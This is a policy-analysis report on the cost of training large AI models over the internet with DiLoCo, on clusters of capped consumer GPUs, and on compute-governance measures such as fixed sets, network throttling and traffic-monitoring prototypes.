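The GH200 is a data-centre chip with up to 144 GB of fast memory. Increasing the number of sites 18-fold, from 34 to 625, yields less than four times as much useful computation. The last two rows already use a hierarchical version of DiLoCo, which arranges the sites in groups.

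To scale further, the simulator splits each replica across two sites. With 2,880 sites, η rises to 0.42, but the total is only 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, for $2.32 billion. That implies each chip does about a fifteenth as much work as in the smaller setups, presumably because it spends most of its time waiting for activations to cross the internet. The efficiency η does not include this waiting time.

These numbers are extrapolations, because Rahman fitted the main factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas. Only the first two rows are within the tested number of replicas, and none is within the tested model sizes. The pipeline results are especially uncertain. With eight stages, a more cautious assumption about activation compression would lower quality-adjusted compute at 2,000 sites by 49%.

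The simulator may be too pessimistic about replica divergence. Its figures imply an efficiency below one half for about 17 replicas, the average number in Covenant-72B, yet that model roughly matched K2, which used only slightly more computation. Newer training data may have helped Covenant-72B, however. The simulator is optimistic in assuming that every site finishes on time and that there is enough good text for the whole run.

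### What bandwidth does to the cost

Rahman also calculated the cheapest way to reach 10^25 FLOP of local-equivalent compute at different connection speeds. The costs cover chips, servers and the rest of the cluster hardware, but not electricity.

| Bandwidth per site | Sites | Model size | H | η | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits | 3,082 | 310 billion | 4 | 0.42 | $2.79 billion |
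| 30 megabits | 168 | 250 billion | 61 | 0.15 | $119 million |
| 100 megabits | 34 | 160 billion | 19 | 0.37 | $30.7 million |
| 300 megabits | 23 | 91 billion | 7 | 0.54 | $18.6 million |
| 1 gigabit | 16 | 91 billion | 2 | 0.82 | $12.9 million |

Training on a single cluster would cost about $10 million. Training over connections of 100 megabits per second would cost roughly three times as much, while at 1 gigabit per second it would cost less than a third more than on the single cluster.

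Bandwidth affects the cost mainly through H. Sites with fast connections can exchange updates every two steps, which leaves the replicas little time to diverge. At 30 megabits per second, the replicas train alone for 61 steps, and the developer has to buy far more hardware to compensate. At 10 megabits per second, the cheapest option is to split each replica across two sites, and the totals imply that the chips work at about 1% of their usual speed.

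The setups in the table don't produce equally good models, because they overtrain by different amounts. After the adjustment for model size, the 10-megabit run counts as 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the 1-gigabit run as 5.7 × 10^24. Per unit of quality-adjusted compute, the slowest connection therefore costs about 130 times as much as the fastest, compared with 216 times in the table.

### A site built from consumer cards

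Rahman's simulator has no gaming cards among its hardware options. One simulated site has the peak 16-bit speed of about 75 RTX 5090s, which would fill nine to ten machines with eight cards each. A local network would connect these machines, and the cap would slow the links inside each one. The simulator has no setting for those links, so a user would have to account for their effect by adjusting each site's MFU.

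The 75 cards have 2,400 GB of memory in total, nearly twice as much as 16 H100s and slightly more than 16 GH200s. But each card has only 32 GB, so the developer has to split the model into very small pieces.

Suppose the model has 91 billion parameters, as in the 1-gigabit case, arranged in 72 layers with a width of 10,240. At 16 bytes per parameter, each layer's training state takes 20 GB. One layer fits on each of 72 cards, and the site's other three cards can hold the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. The site then runs one pipeline with 72 stages for the layers.

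Rahman's totals imply that chips reach about 40% of their peak, or 168 TFLOP/s for an RTX 5090 doing 8-bit arithmetic. At that speed, each card in the middle of the pipeline transfers about 0.9 GB/s each way. The capped path inside a machine carries about 16 GB/s each way, so these transfers would lengthen training by about 6% even if none overlapped with computing. The same traffic would fill nearly three quarters of a 10-gigabit port between machines, and a 1-gigabit network would be far too slow.

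The assumed speed is harder to reach than the bandwidth. Each card has only about 12 GB left for activations, so it would have to recompute most of them and run at 224 TFLOP/s to deliver 168 TFLOP/s of useful work. The cards that trained Puro-2B averaged 192 to 238 TFLOP/s, but the model was much smaller and the links were faster.

If the cap slows each site, the developer needs a more than proportional increase in the number of sites to compensate, because each added site makes the others less efficient. In the simulation, increasing the number of sites 4.9 times, from 7 to 34, triples the useful computation. At that rate, offsetting a 6% slowdown from the cap would take about 9% more sites. Even if the cap halved each site's speed, the developer would need only 2.7 times as many sites, whereas reducing bandwidth from 100 to 30 megabits per second multiplies the cost by 3.9.

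Making each eight-card machine a separate site would avoid the need for a local network, but would limit each replica to at most 16 billion parameters. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in the same time would take more than 800 machines, and a model that small would have to train on hundreds of trillions of tokens in total, compared with 14.8 trillion for DeepSeek-V3. Memory per machine would therefore rule out this setup well before the cap mattered.

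### Thousands of capped cards on one local network

A developer with thousands of cards in one place could synchronise at every step and avoid DiLoCo's losses, but the length of the pipeline would then be a problem. Only a limited number of sequences can usefully share a step, so adding replicas leaves each one with fewer sequences to keep its 72 pipeline stages busy.

Training the 91-billion-parameter model with 10^25 FLOP takes about 18 trillion tokens. Under the batch-size rule from the worked estimate, a step can use up to 30 million tokens, or about 7,400 sequences. Cutting each sequence into four slices, as MEPipe does, reduces the idle time. Tensor parallelism over the eight cards in each machine could be used instead. It shortens the pipeline to nine stages but depends on the links that the cap restricts.

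The table shows the share of time that the cards spend computing in each layout, before any gradient exchange. It counts only the cards that hold layers.

| Cards | Sequences per replica | 72-stage pipeline, under the cap | Tensor parallelism with P2P | Tensor parallelism with an H100's NVLink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,152 | 464 | 96% | 51% | 94% |
| 7,200 | 74 | 81% | 50% | 92% |
| 18,720 | 29 | 62% | 48% | 88% |

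P2P would not help at any of these sizes, because tensor parallelism would still be too slow. NVLink would help on the larger clusters. Without it, computing and idle time together are about 14% longer on 7,200 cards and 43% longer on 18,720.

At those sizes, the network adds even more time than the lack of NVLink. Exchanging gradients over 100-gigabit Ethernet takes about 3.2 seconds per step if it doesn't overlap with computing, while the lack of NVLink adds 2.1 seconds per step on 7,200 cards and 2.6 on 18,720. In theory, 7,200 capped cards could still finish the run in under five months, though no one has reported training a language model on nearly that many gaming cards.

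Splitting the largest cluster into eight groups that rarely synchronise would not clearly help. The usable batch would roughly double and the pipelines would be busier, but the loss from having eight replicas would cancel most of the gain.

### What 2012 gaming cards could have trained

An earlier simulation reached a far larger size with consumer cards. In *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) simulate how large a model developers could have trained with the GTX 580, a gaming card with 3 GB of memory. In 2012, researchers used two of these cards to train AlexNet, an image recognition model that helped start the current wave of AI.

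The largest simulated training run that could finish in three months while keeping the cards above 80% of their best sustainable utilisation was 10^26 FLOP. It would have needed 16 million cards, costing about $5 billion before any other equipment or expenses. The best layout combined 1,024 replicas, 32 pipeline stages and tensor parallelism over 512 cards.

Tensor parallelism on that scale is consistent with the estimates for capped cards because the GTX 580 was so slow that its links were fast by comparison. Erdil and Besiroglu assume 8 GB/s per card inside a machine and 1 GB/s between machines, counting both directions. A GTX 580 performs only 1.58 TFLOP/s, so it has about 5 GB/s of bandwidth inside the machine for every TFLOP/s, compared with about 0.9 for an H100 with NVLink and about 0.15 for a capped RTX 5090. The GTX 580 used 32-bit numbers, which take twice as much space as 16-bit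 numbers, but this offsets only part of the difference.

The exercise therefore shows that huge numbers of weak cards can train a large model if their links are fast enough relative to their arithmetic, but not that a modern gaming card's links are that fast. It also assumes ideal conditions, while a real cluster of 16 million cards would have frequent hardware failures.

### Bandwidth or hardware?

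Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year for leading models. The internet runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than the largest runs in data centres. If both trends continued, closing the gap would take about five and a half years.

Epoch AI expects bandwidth to be the smaller problem. It estimates that sending 4-bit numbers and only a quarter of the values would let a run like INTELLECT-1 train a model eight times as large. At the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, training it would take 64 times as much computation. Exchanging updates during training could add another factor of four.

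Gathering enough hardware looks harder. The largest active network that Epoch AI found did about 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, some 300 times less than a leading data centre. Two precedents suggest how much such networks could grow:

- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second. In 100 days, that would amount to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.
- Bitcoin's mining network represents about $30 billion of infrastructure. Spent on AI hardware, that sum would pay for a site able to train a model with about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

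Epoch AI concludes that networks for training across many machines could become 30 to 3,000 times as large, enough for three to six more years of growth. It considers them unlikely to catch up with leading developers this decade.

Growth seems to have slowed since. If compute had kept growing 20-fold a year, the largest run would have reached about 2 × 10^24 FLOP by May 2026. The largest DiLoCo run that Rahman could cite that month, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. A few big projects determine this trend, so falling several months behind it is only weak evidence of a slowdown.

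About 12,000 RTX 5090s have a combined peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic equal to the Folding@home figure. One company could buy that many cards, so the supply of hardware depends at least as much on the consumer GPU market as on volunteers.

### How many consumer GPUs could China stockpile?

In 2024, IAPS estimated that a well-funded Chinese effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of consumer GPUs over ten years, and that better policy and enforcement could reduce the number by about two thirds. It modelled three scenarios up to 2035: legal imports small enough to avoid provoking tighter controls, massive legal purchases, and stricter enforcement that forces some of the trade underground. IAPS considers massive purchases implausible, because the United States would probably respond, and treats that scenario as an upper bound.

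According to IAPS, data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as consumer GPUs in 2025 and five times as fast by 2035. It attributes the gap mainly to consumer GPUs' lower arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, assuming engineers do enough work to solve the practical problems. The factor of three is plausible because Covenant's B200s averaged about 500 TFLOP/s each, 2.1 to 2.6 times as much as the RTX 5090s that trained Puro-2B, and the RTX 5090s had an easier workload.

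Purchases have grown faster than IAPS expected. Chinese technology companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs within a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*, which cites the Financial Times. That matches the number in the ten-year forecast, but the cards belong to many companies and are used for AI work in general, so they are not one training cluster.

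Demand has also shifted towards workstation cards. Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reports that Chinese customers had ordered more than six million RTX PRO 5500s, at about $11,400 each for the three largest buyers. One source said Nvidia might supply only 5 to 10% of the requested quantities, which would still be 300,000 to 600,000 cards. A cap that applied only to gaming cards would not cover these workstation cards.

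The price advantage of gaming cards has shrunk. By September 2026, the cheapest RTX 5090s in the United States cost more than $5,000, up from $1,999 at launch, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026). The 75 cards for one simulated site would then cost at least $375,000, compared with about $150,000 at the launch price. Rahman assumes $400,000 for 16 H100s and $350,000 for 50 A100s, so the three options cost about the same for equal peak speed.

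IAPS expected demand for consumer GPUs to depend mostly on the supply of China's own chips, and also on smuggling and access to foreign cloud services. It thought plentiful domestic chips would leave little reason to buy gaming cards. Chinese production of AI chips has since doubled within a year, but Tom's Hardware reports that it still can't meet demand, so companies are buying both domestic chips and gaming cards.

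Smuggling has supplied more computing power than a million gaming cards would. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. A million consumer cards would amount to about 210,000 H100-equivalents even if every one were an RTX 5090. Export-compliant cards and overseas rentals of Nvidia chips are both running short, according to Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026).

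IAPS also predicted that a stockpile would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to match the computation it expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5. Rahman quotes Epoch AI's estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. At 168 TFLOP/s each, 100,000 RTX 5090s would perform that much computation in about two weeks for GPT-4 and six and a half weeks for GPT-5, which supports the prediction if all the cards can work efficiently on one model. However, even 18,720 cards would lose much of their speed in the layout above. Puro-2B, which was trained on 96 gaming cards, took about 1/1,200 as much computation as GPT-4.

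## Capping the links between machines instead

The cap on consumer cards slows traffic inside a machine, but in most of the cases so far the network between machines slowed training more. Some researchers propose instead to keep the links inside a small group of chips fast and restrict the traffic that leaves the group. Each group could still run a finished model for users or train a small one, but many groups together could not efficiently train a large one.

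### The fixed set

Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, proposed this kind of cap in 2024 under the name "fixed set". The chips in a fixed set, or pod, can exchange data with one another at full speed but with everything else only very slowly. The 2022 US export threshold, by contrast, applied to a chip's total transfer rate, regardless of what the chip was connected to.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that would each be authorised to connect only to the others in their pod. A hardware root of trust, a protected circuit that can verify the rest of the chip, would guard this setting against tampering. The chips would test themselves for altered firmware or extra pod members, and stop working if they detected either.

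In a more flexible version, every chip has a cryptographic identity and can connect to a limited number of other chips. Only an authorised body, such as a regulator, can change that limit. Either version could work by encrypting everything a chip sends to other chips, so that only chips with the right keys can read it. The H100 already has circuits that encrypt PCIe traffic, but its NVLink ports would probably need them too. Repairs would also be difficult, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and a pod that can't accept any new chips can't replace them.

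Rahman writes that the fixed set doesn't exist on current hardware, and that it could be added to cards already sold only if their chips already had certain firmware. New chips with such limits would take several years to develop, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025).

A driver update would be a weak substitute on gaming cards because modified drivers already remove Nvidia's block on P2P. IAPS also cites news reports that Chinese workshops rebuild consumer GPUs with upgraded memory chips or in a different physical format, so a limit on the card would also have to withstand hardware changes.

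### Slowing the network equipment

The equipment that connects existing chips could impose a similar limit. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) suggest network equipment with a physical switch between a fast and a very slow setting. Inspectors and security cameras would check the switch without access to the operator's code or data. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready in under two years.

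Their example uses Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, and pods of 128 H100s:

1. In ordinary training, each pod sends and receives about 812 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB/s each way.
2. A pod that runs the finished model for users only has to receive and send text. At 40,000 tokens per second and 17 bits per token, that is 85 kB/s, about 1.5 million times less.
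3. Low-communication training narrows the gap. If pods synchronise a hundredth as often and compress their updates 100 times, they need only 13.1 MB/s.
4. To make even that kind of training about 100 times slower, the limit has to be around 125 kB/s, or 1 megabit per second. This is still slightly more than the text requires.

Pipelines between pods would also be very slow. For a model with a width of 5,000, the limit allows 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression, while Meta's training run processed 2.6 million per second.

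Scher and Thiergart call these figures illustrative. The 405-billion-parameter model would take 75 days to load at this speed, so they suggest allowing full speed occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. That exception would have to cover only incoming data, because full speed in both directions would also let pods exchange gradients.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* is more sceptical. It cites Google DeepMind's Streaming DiLoCo, which cut the required bandwidth roughly a hundredfold, and recommends fixed sets only alongside measures that track or limit total computing.

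### A prototype with four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested the idea on two rented nodes connected by 100-gigabit Ethernet. Each node had two 80 GB PCIe A100s and no NVLink, and the network had no GPUDirect RDMA. This setup resembles a small cluster of capped consumer cards more than a modern data centre, although an A100 supports P2P.

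A program on each node recorded how much data passed through the network card and over PCIe. The table shows the traffic between the nodes.

| Workload | Traffic between nodes |
|---|---|
| Training Llama 3.1 8B or a smaller mixture-of-experts model, fully sharded | 2 to 3 GB/s on average |
| Training Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo, 500 inner steps | Almost none, with spikes of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s |
| Answering text requests | About 10 kB/s |
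| Generating images, one request every two seconds | Up to about 700 kB/s |

DiLoCo reduced total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but its traffic spikes were still clearly distinguishable from the traffic of a model answering requests.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin therefore propose one alert for traffic above 1 MB/s and another for more than 2 GB in an hour. They also suggest a hard limit of 1 MB/s, which they expect to stop prohibited training from finishing in a reasonable time. That limit equals 8 megabits per second, eight times as high as Scher and Thiergart's.

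They measured unrestricted traffic, so the effect of a hard limit has to be calculated. At 2 GB/s, sending 10 TB takes about 80 minutes. At 1 MB/s it would take 116 days, which supports their claim for ordinary training. At the same 1 MB/s, sending the 100 GB of the DiLoCo run would take 28 hours.

#### One synchronisation at 1 MB/s

A cap on the links between machines would limit training less if the nodes compressed their updates, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test. Without compression, a set of 16-bit updates for an 8-billion-parameter model is 16 GB. With two nodes, each sends and receives one set per synchronisation.

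| | Uncompressed | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| Data each way | 16 GB | 160 MB |
| Time at 1 MB/s | 4.4 hours | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| Time at 125 kB/s | 36 hours | 21 minutes |

How much these times slow training depends on how much computing happens between synchronisations. Suppose each node has eight consumer cards at 100 TFLOP/s each and processes 500,000 tokens per step. A step then takes 30 seconds, and 500 steps take 4.2 hours. At 1 MB/s, an uncompressed exchange roughly doubles that time, while a compressed one adds about 1%. Averaged over the whole round, the compressed exchange uses about 10 kB/s, the same as answering text requests.

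The prototype therefore shows that the limit works against ordinary training and that uncompressed DiLoCo is easy to detect. It doesn't show that a limit of 1 MB/s would stop DiLoCo with compression. Hundredfold compression is already feasible, since the Covenant-72B run compressed its updates by a factor of 146.

Compressed training is less effective than the 1% suggests, for two reasons. First, each Covenant participant downloaded every other participant's updates. With 20 participants and an 8-billion-parameter model, that would be about 4.2 GB per round, which would take 70 minutes at 1 MB/s and lengthen training by 28%. Second, long intervals between synchronisations can harm the model. Scher and Thiergart note that a 1.1-billion-parameter reproduction of DiLoCo was slightly worse than ordinary training when it used 125 inner steps, and worse still with 500. Covenant-72B synchronised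 every 30 steps, so it did not test strong compression combined with 500 steps.

#### Why slow groups are harder to cap

The same limit affects a fast group of chips much more than a slow one. Suppose a group performs S operations per second, can send W bytes per second and compresses its updates c times. Training on T tokens takes 6PT/S seconds for a model with P parameters, and sending the 16-bit updates takes 2P/(cW). The two are equal when

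T = S / (3cW)

Computing time and sending time are both proportional to model size, so model size cancels out, as it did for ordinary data parallelism. With hundredfold compression at 1 MB/s, eight consumer cards need to process about 2.7 million tokens between exchanges for computing to take as long as sending. A pod of 128 H100s at 400 TFLOP/s each needs 170 million, because it is 64 times as fast.

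A regulator could lower the limit for slower groups. But making the eight-card nodes in the example 100 times slower would require a limit of about 100 bytes per second, a hundredth of the traffic that Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured for text requests. At this group size, no single speed limit blocks compressed training without affecting ordinary use of a model.

Memory still limits the size of the model that such small groups can train. Eight 32 GB cards can hold the training state of at most 16 billion parameters, so a larger model needs a pipeline between groups. In the six-node layout for a 72-billion-parameter model, a node in the middle sends about 0.23 GB/s, which is 230 times the proposed limit. If the hundredfold activation compression that Pluralis used on an 8-billion-parameter model also worked at this size, the traffic would fall to 2.3 times the limit.

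#### What the developers of the prototype doubt

Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe their work as a starting point and are less confident about its details than its conclusions. Their most serious reservation is that the software runs on the computers of the organisation it checks, which makes false reports trivially easy. It also samples traffic only every 15 seconds and doesn't monitor every possible connection. A reliable version would need secure hardware. They cite a separate 2026 prototype by Amodo that limits traffic with programmable network processors.

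They also doubt that the gap between training and ordinary use will last. Better low-communication methods could close it. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, may need little traffic between nodes because most of the work is running the model rather than updating it. Methods that train only a small fraction of the parameters may also need little traffic.

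Some legitimate uses could exceed the limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of 72 GPUs running DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, needs about 1.4 MB/s for text alone. They propose negotiating a different limit when an operator can show that it needs one.

### Data-centre networks and home broadband

Rahman also considers bandwidth caps but doesn't recommend them. In a ranking of countermeasures against hidden training, Rahman rates the caps' effectiveness as high against private groups and low against states. Rahman rates their burden on everyone else as "extreme", the worst rating on the list.

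This doesn't necessarily contradict Sarbakysh and Moskvin, because the two proposals concern different connections. Sarbakysh and Moskvin want to limit the internal network of a known data centre whose operator has agreed to prove what it is doing. Rahman considers a developer who hides many small sites and connects them over the internet. A regulator who doesn't know where those sites are could limit their connections only by slowing everyone's broadband.

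Rahman agrees that slow connections would hurt such a developer, since the simulated cost of a large run rose steeply at 10 megabits per second, close to the prototype's limit. But keeping the developer's connections that slow would be difficult. A site with hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips can easily afford fast internet, and there are too many broadband customers to check. Rahman's hidden sites need less than 40 megabits per second, while US connections average 310 for downloads and 57 for uploads. Monitoring internet traffic would not help much, because most of it is encrypted and developers can vary its pattern.

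Rahman thinks a fixed set would directly block the traffic that DiLoCo needs, if chips had one. Rahman recommends a registry of chips with location checks, though many existing chips couldn't support those checks either. Rahman also recommends rewards for whistleblowers, inspections at short notice and a rule that sites must register if they have more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the type in data-centre chips. Gaming cards use a different type, so a site full of them would have to register only if it exceeded the separate limit on computing power, equal to 16 H100s or about 75 RTX 5090s.

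### Where a limit on gaming cards could go

A gaming card has no network port and sends everything through the computer it is in, so it can't detect whether the data will stay in that computer or leave it. Encryption doesn't solve this, because programs must be able to read what the card sends back and could then forward it to another machine.

O'Gara and colleagues identify the path through the host computer as a general weakness of fixed sets, and suggest lengthening the delay on PCIe connections as a possible deterrent. That path is a slower alternative to NVLink on data-centre chips that have it, but a capped gaming card normally uses it for all its traffic, including games.

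The table compares the places where a limit could apply, using 1 MB/s as the example everywhere except in the first row.

| Place | Effect on training | Effect on other users |
|---|---|---|
| Between cards in one machine (the present cap) | Usually small, since the network stays as fast as before | Almost none for games |
| Each card's PCIe connection | Large, because it also blocks ordinary pipelines inside the machine | Filling 32 GB of card memory takes 9 hours |
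| The computer's network port | Blocks ordinary data parallelism, but not all compressed training | Downloading a 100 GB game takes 28 hours |
| Home broadband | Similar, for sites connected over the internet | The same delay for every household |
| A data centre's internal network | Similar, for machines in that data centre | None for gamers, but slower model loading and possibly no video generation |

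A limit on the card's own connection would be the most restrictive. In the worked estimate, a card in the middle of the pipeline sends about 0.55 GB/s, 550 times the limit. Without strong compression, each card would have to hold a whole model, which would limit the model to about 2 billion parameters.

Restricting only outgoing data would affect gamers less, because games mainly load data onto the card and the finished picture usually goes straight to the monitor. But some laptops send every picture back through main memory, and an uncompressed 4K picture is 33 MB, which would take 33 seconds at 1 MB/s. Screen recording, video editing, 3D rendering and scientific computing also need results back from the card quickly. A limit high enough for these uses would easily allow compressed training updates through.

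A limit on the network port would depend on parts that the GPU maker doesn't control. Standard network cards are cheap and interchangeable, so the owner of a PC can easily replace one. To enforce the limit, a government would need network hardware makers to cooperate and would have to restrict equipment that has nothing to do with AI.

Most advocates of limits between machines exclude consumer hardware for such reasons. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) write in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that limits built into chips should not affect consumer uses. Scher and Thiergart likewise exclude most GPUs not meant for data centres from their scheme. O'Gara and colleagues point out that Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep the consumer and data-centre markets separate, since some customers have breached its terms by connecting large numbers of gaming cards for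 AI training. Nvidia's incentive to look for a technical limit doesn't make one easier to build.

The most practical option is to limit the network of any data centre with many gaming cards. This works the same way for every type of GPU and doesn't affect gamers. But inspectors would need to know where the cards are and have access to the building. Countries that have signed an agreement could arrange this. The United States can't use export rules alone to impose the limit on cards already in China.
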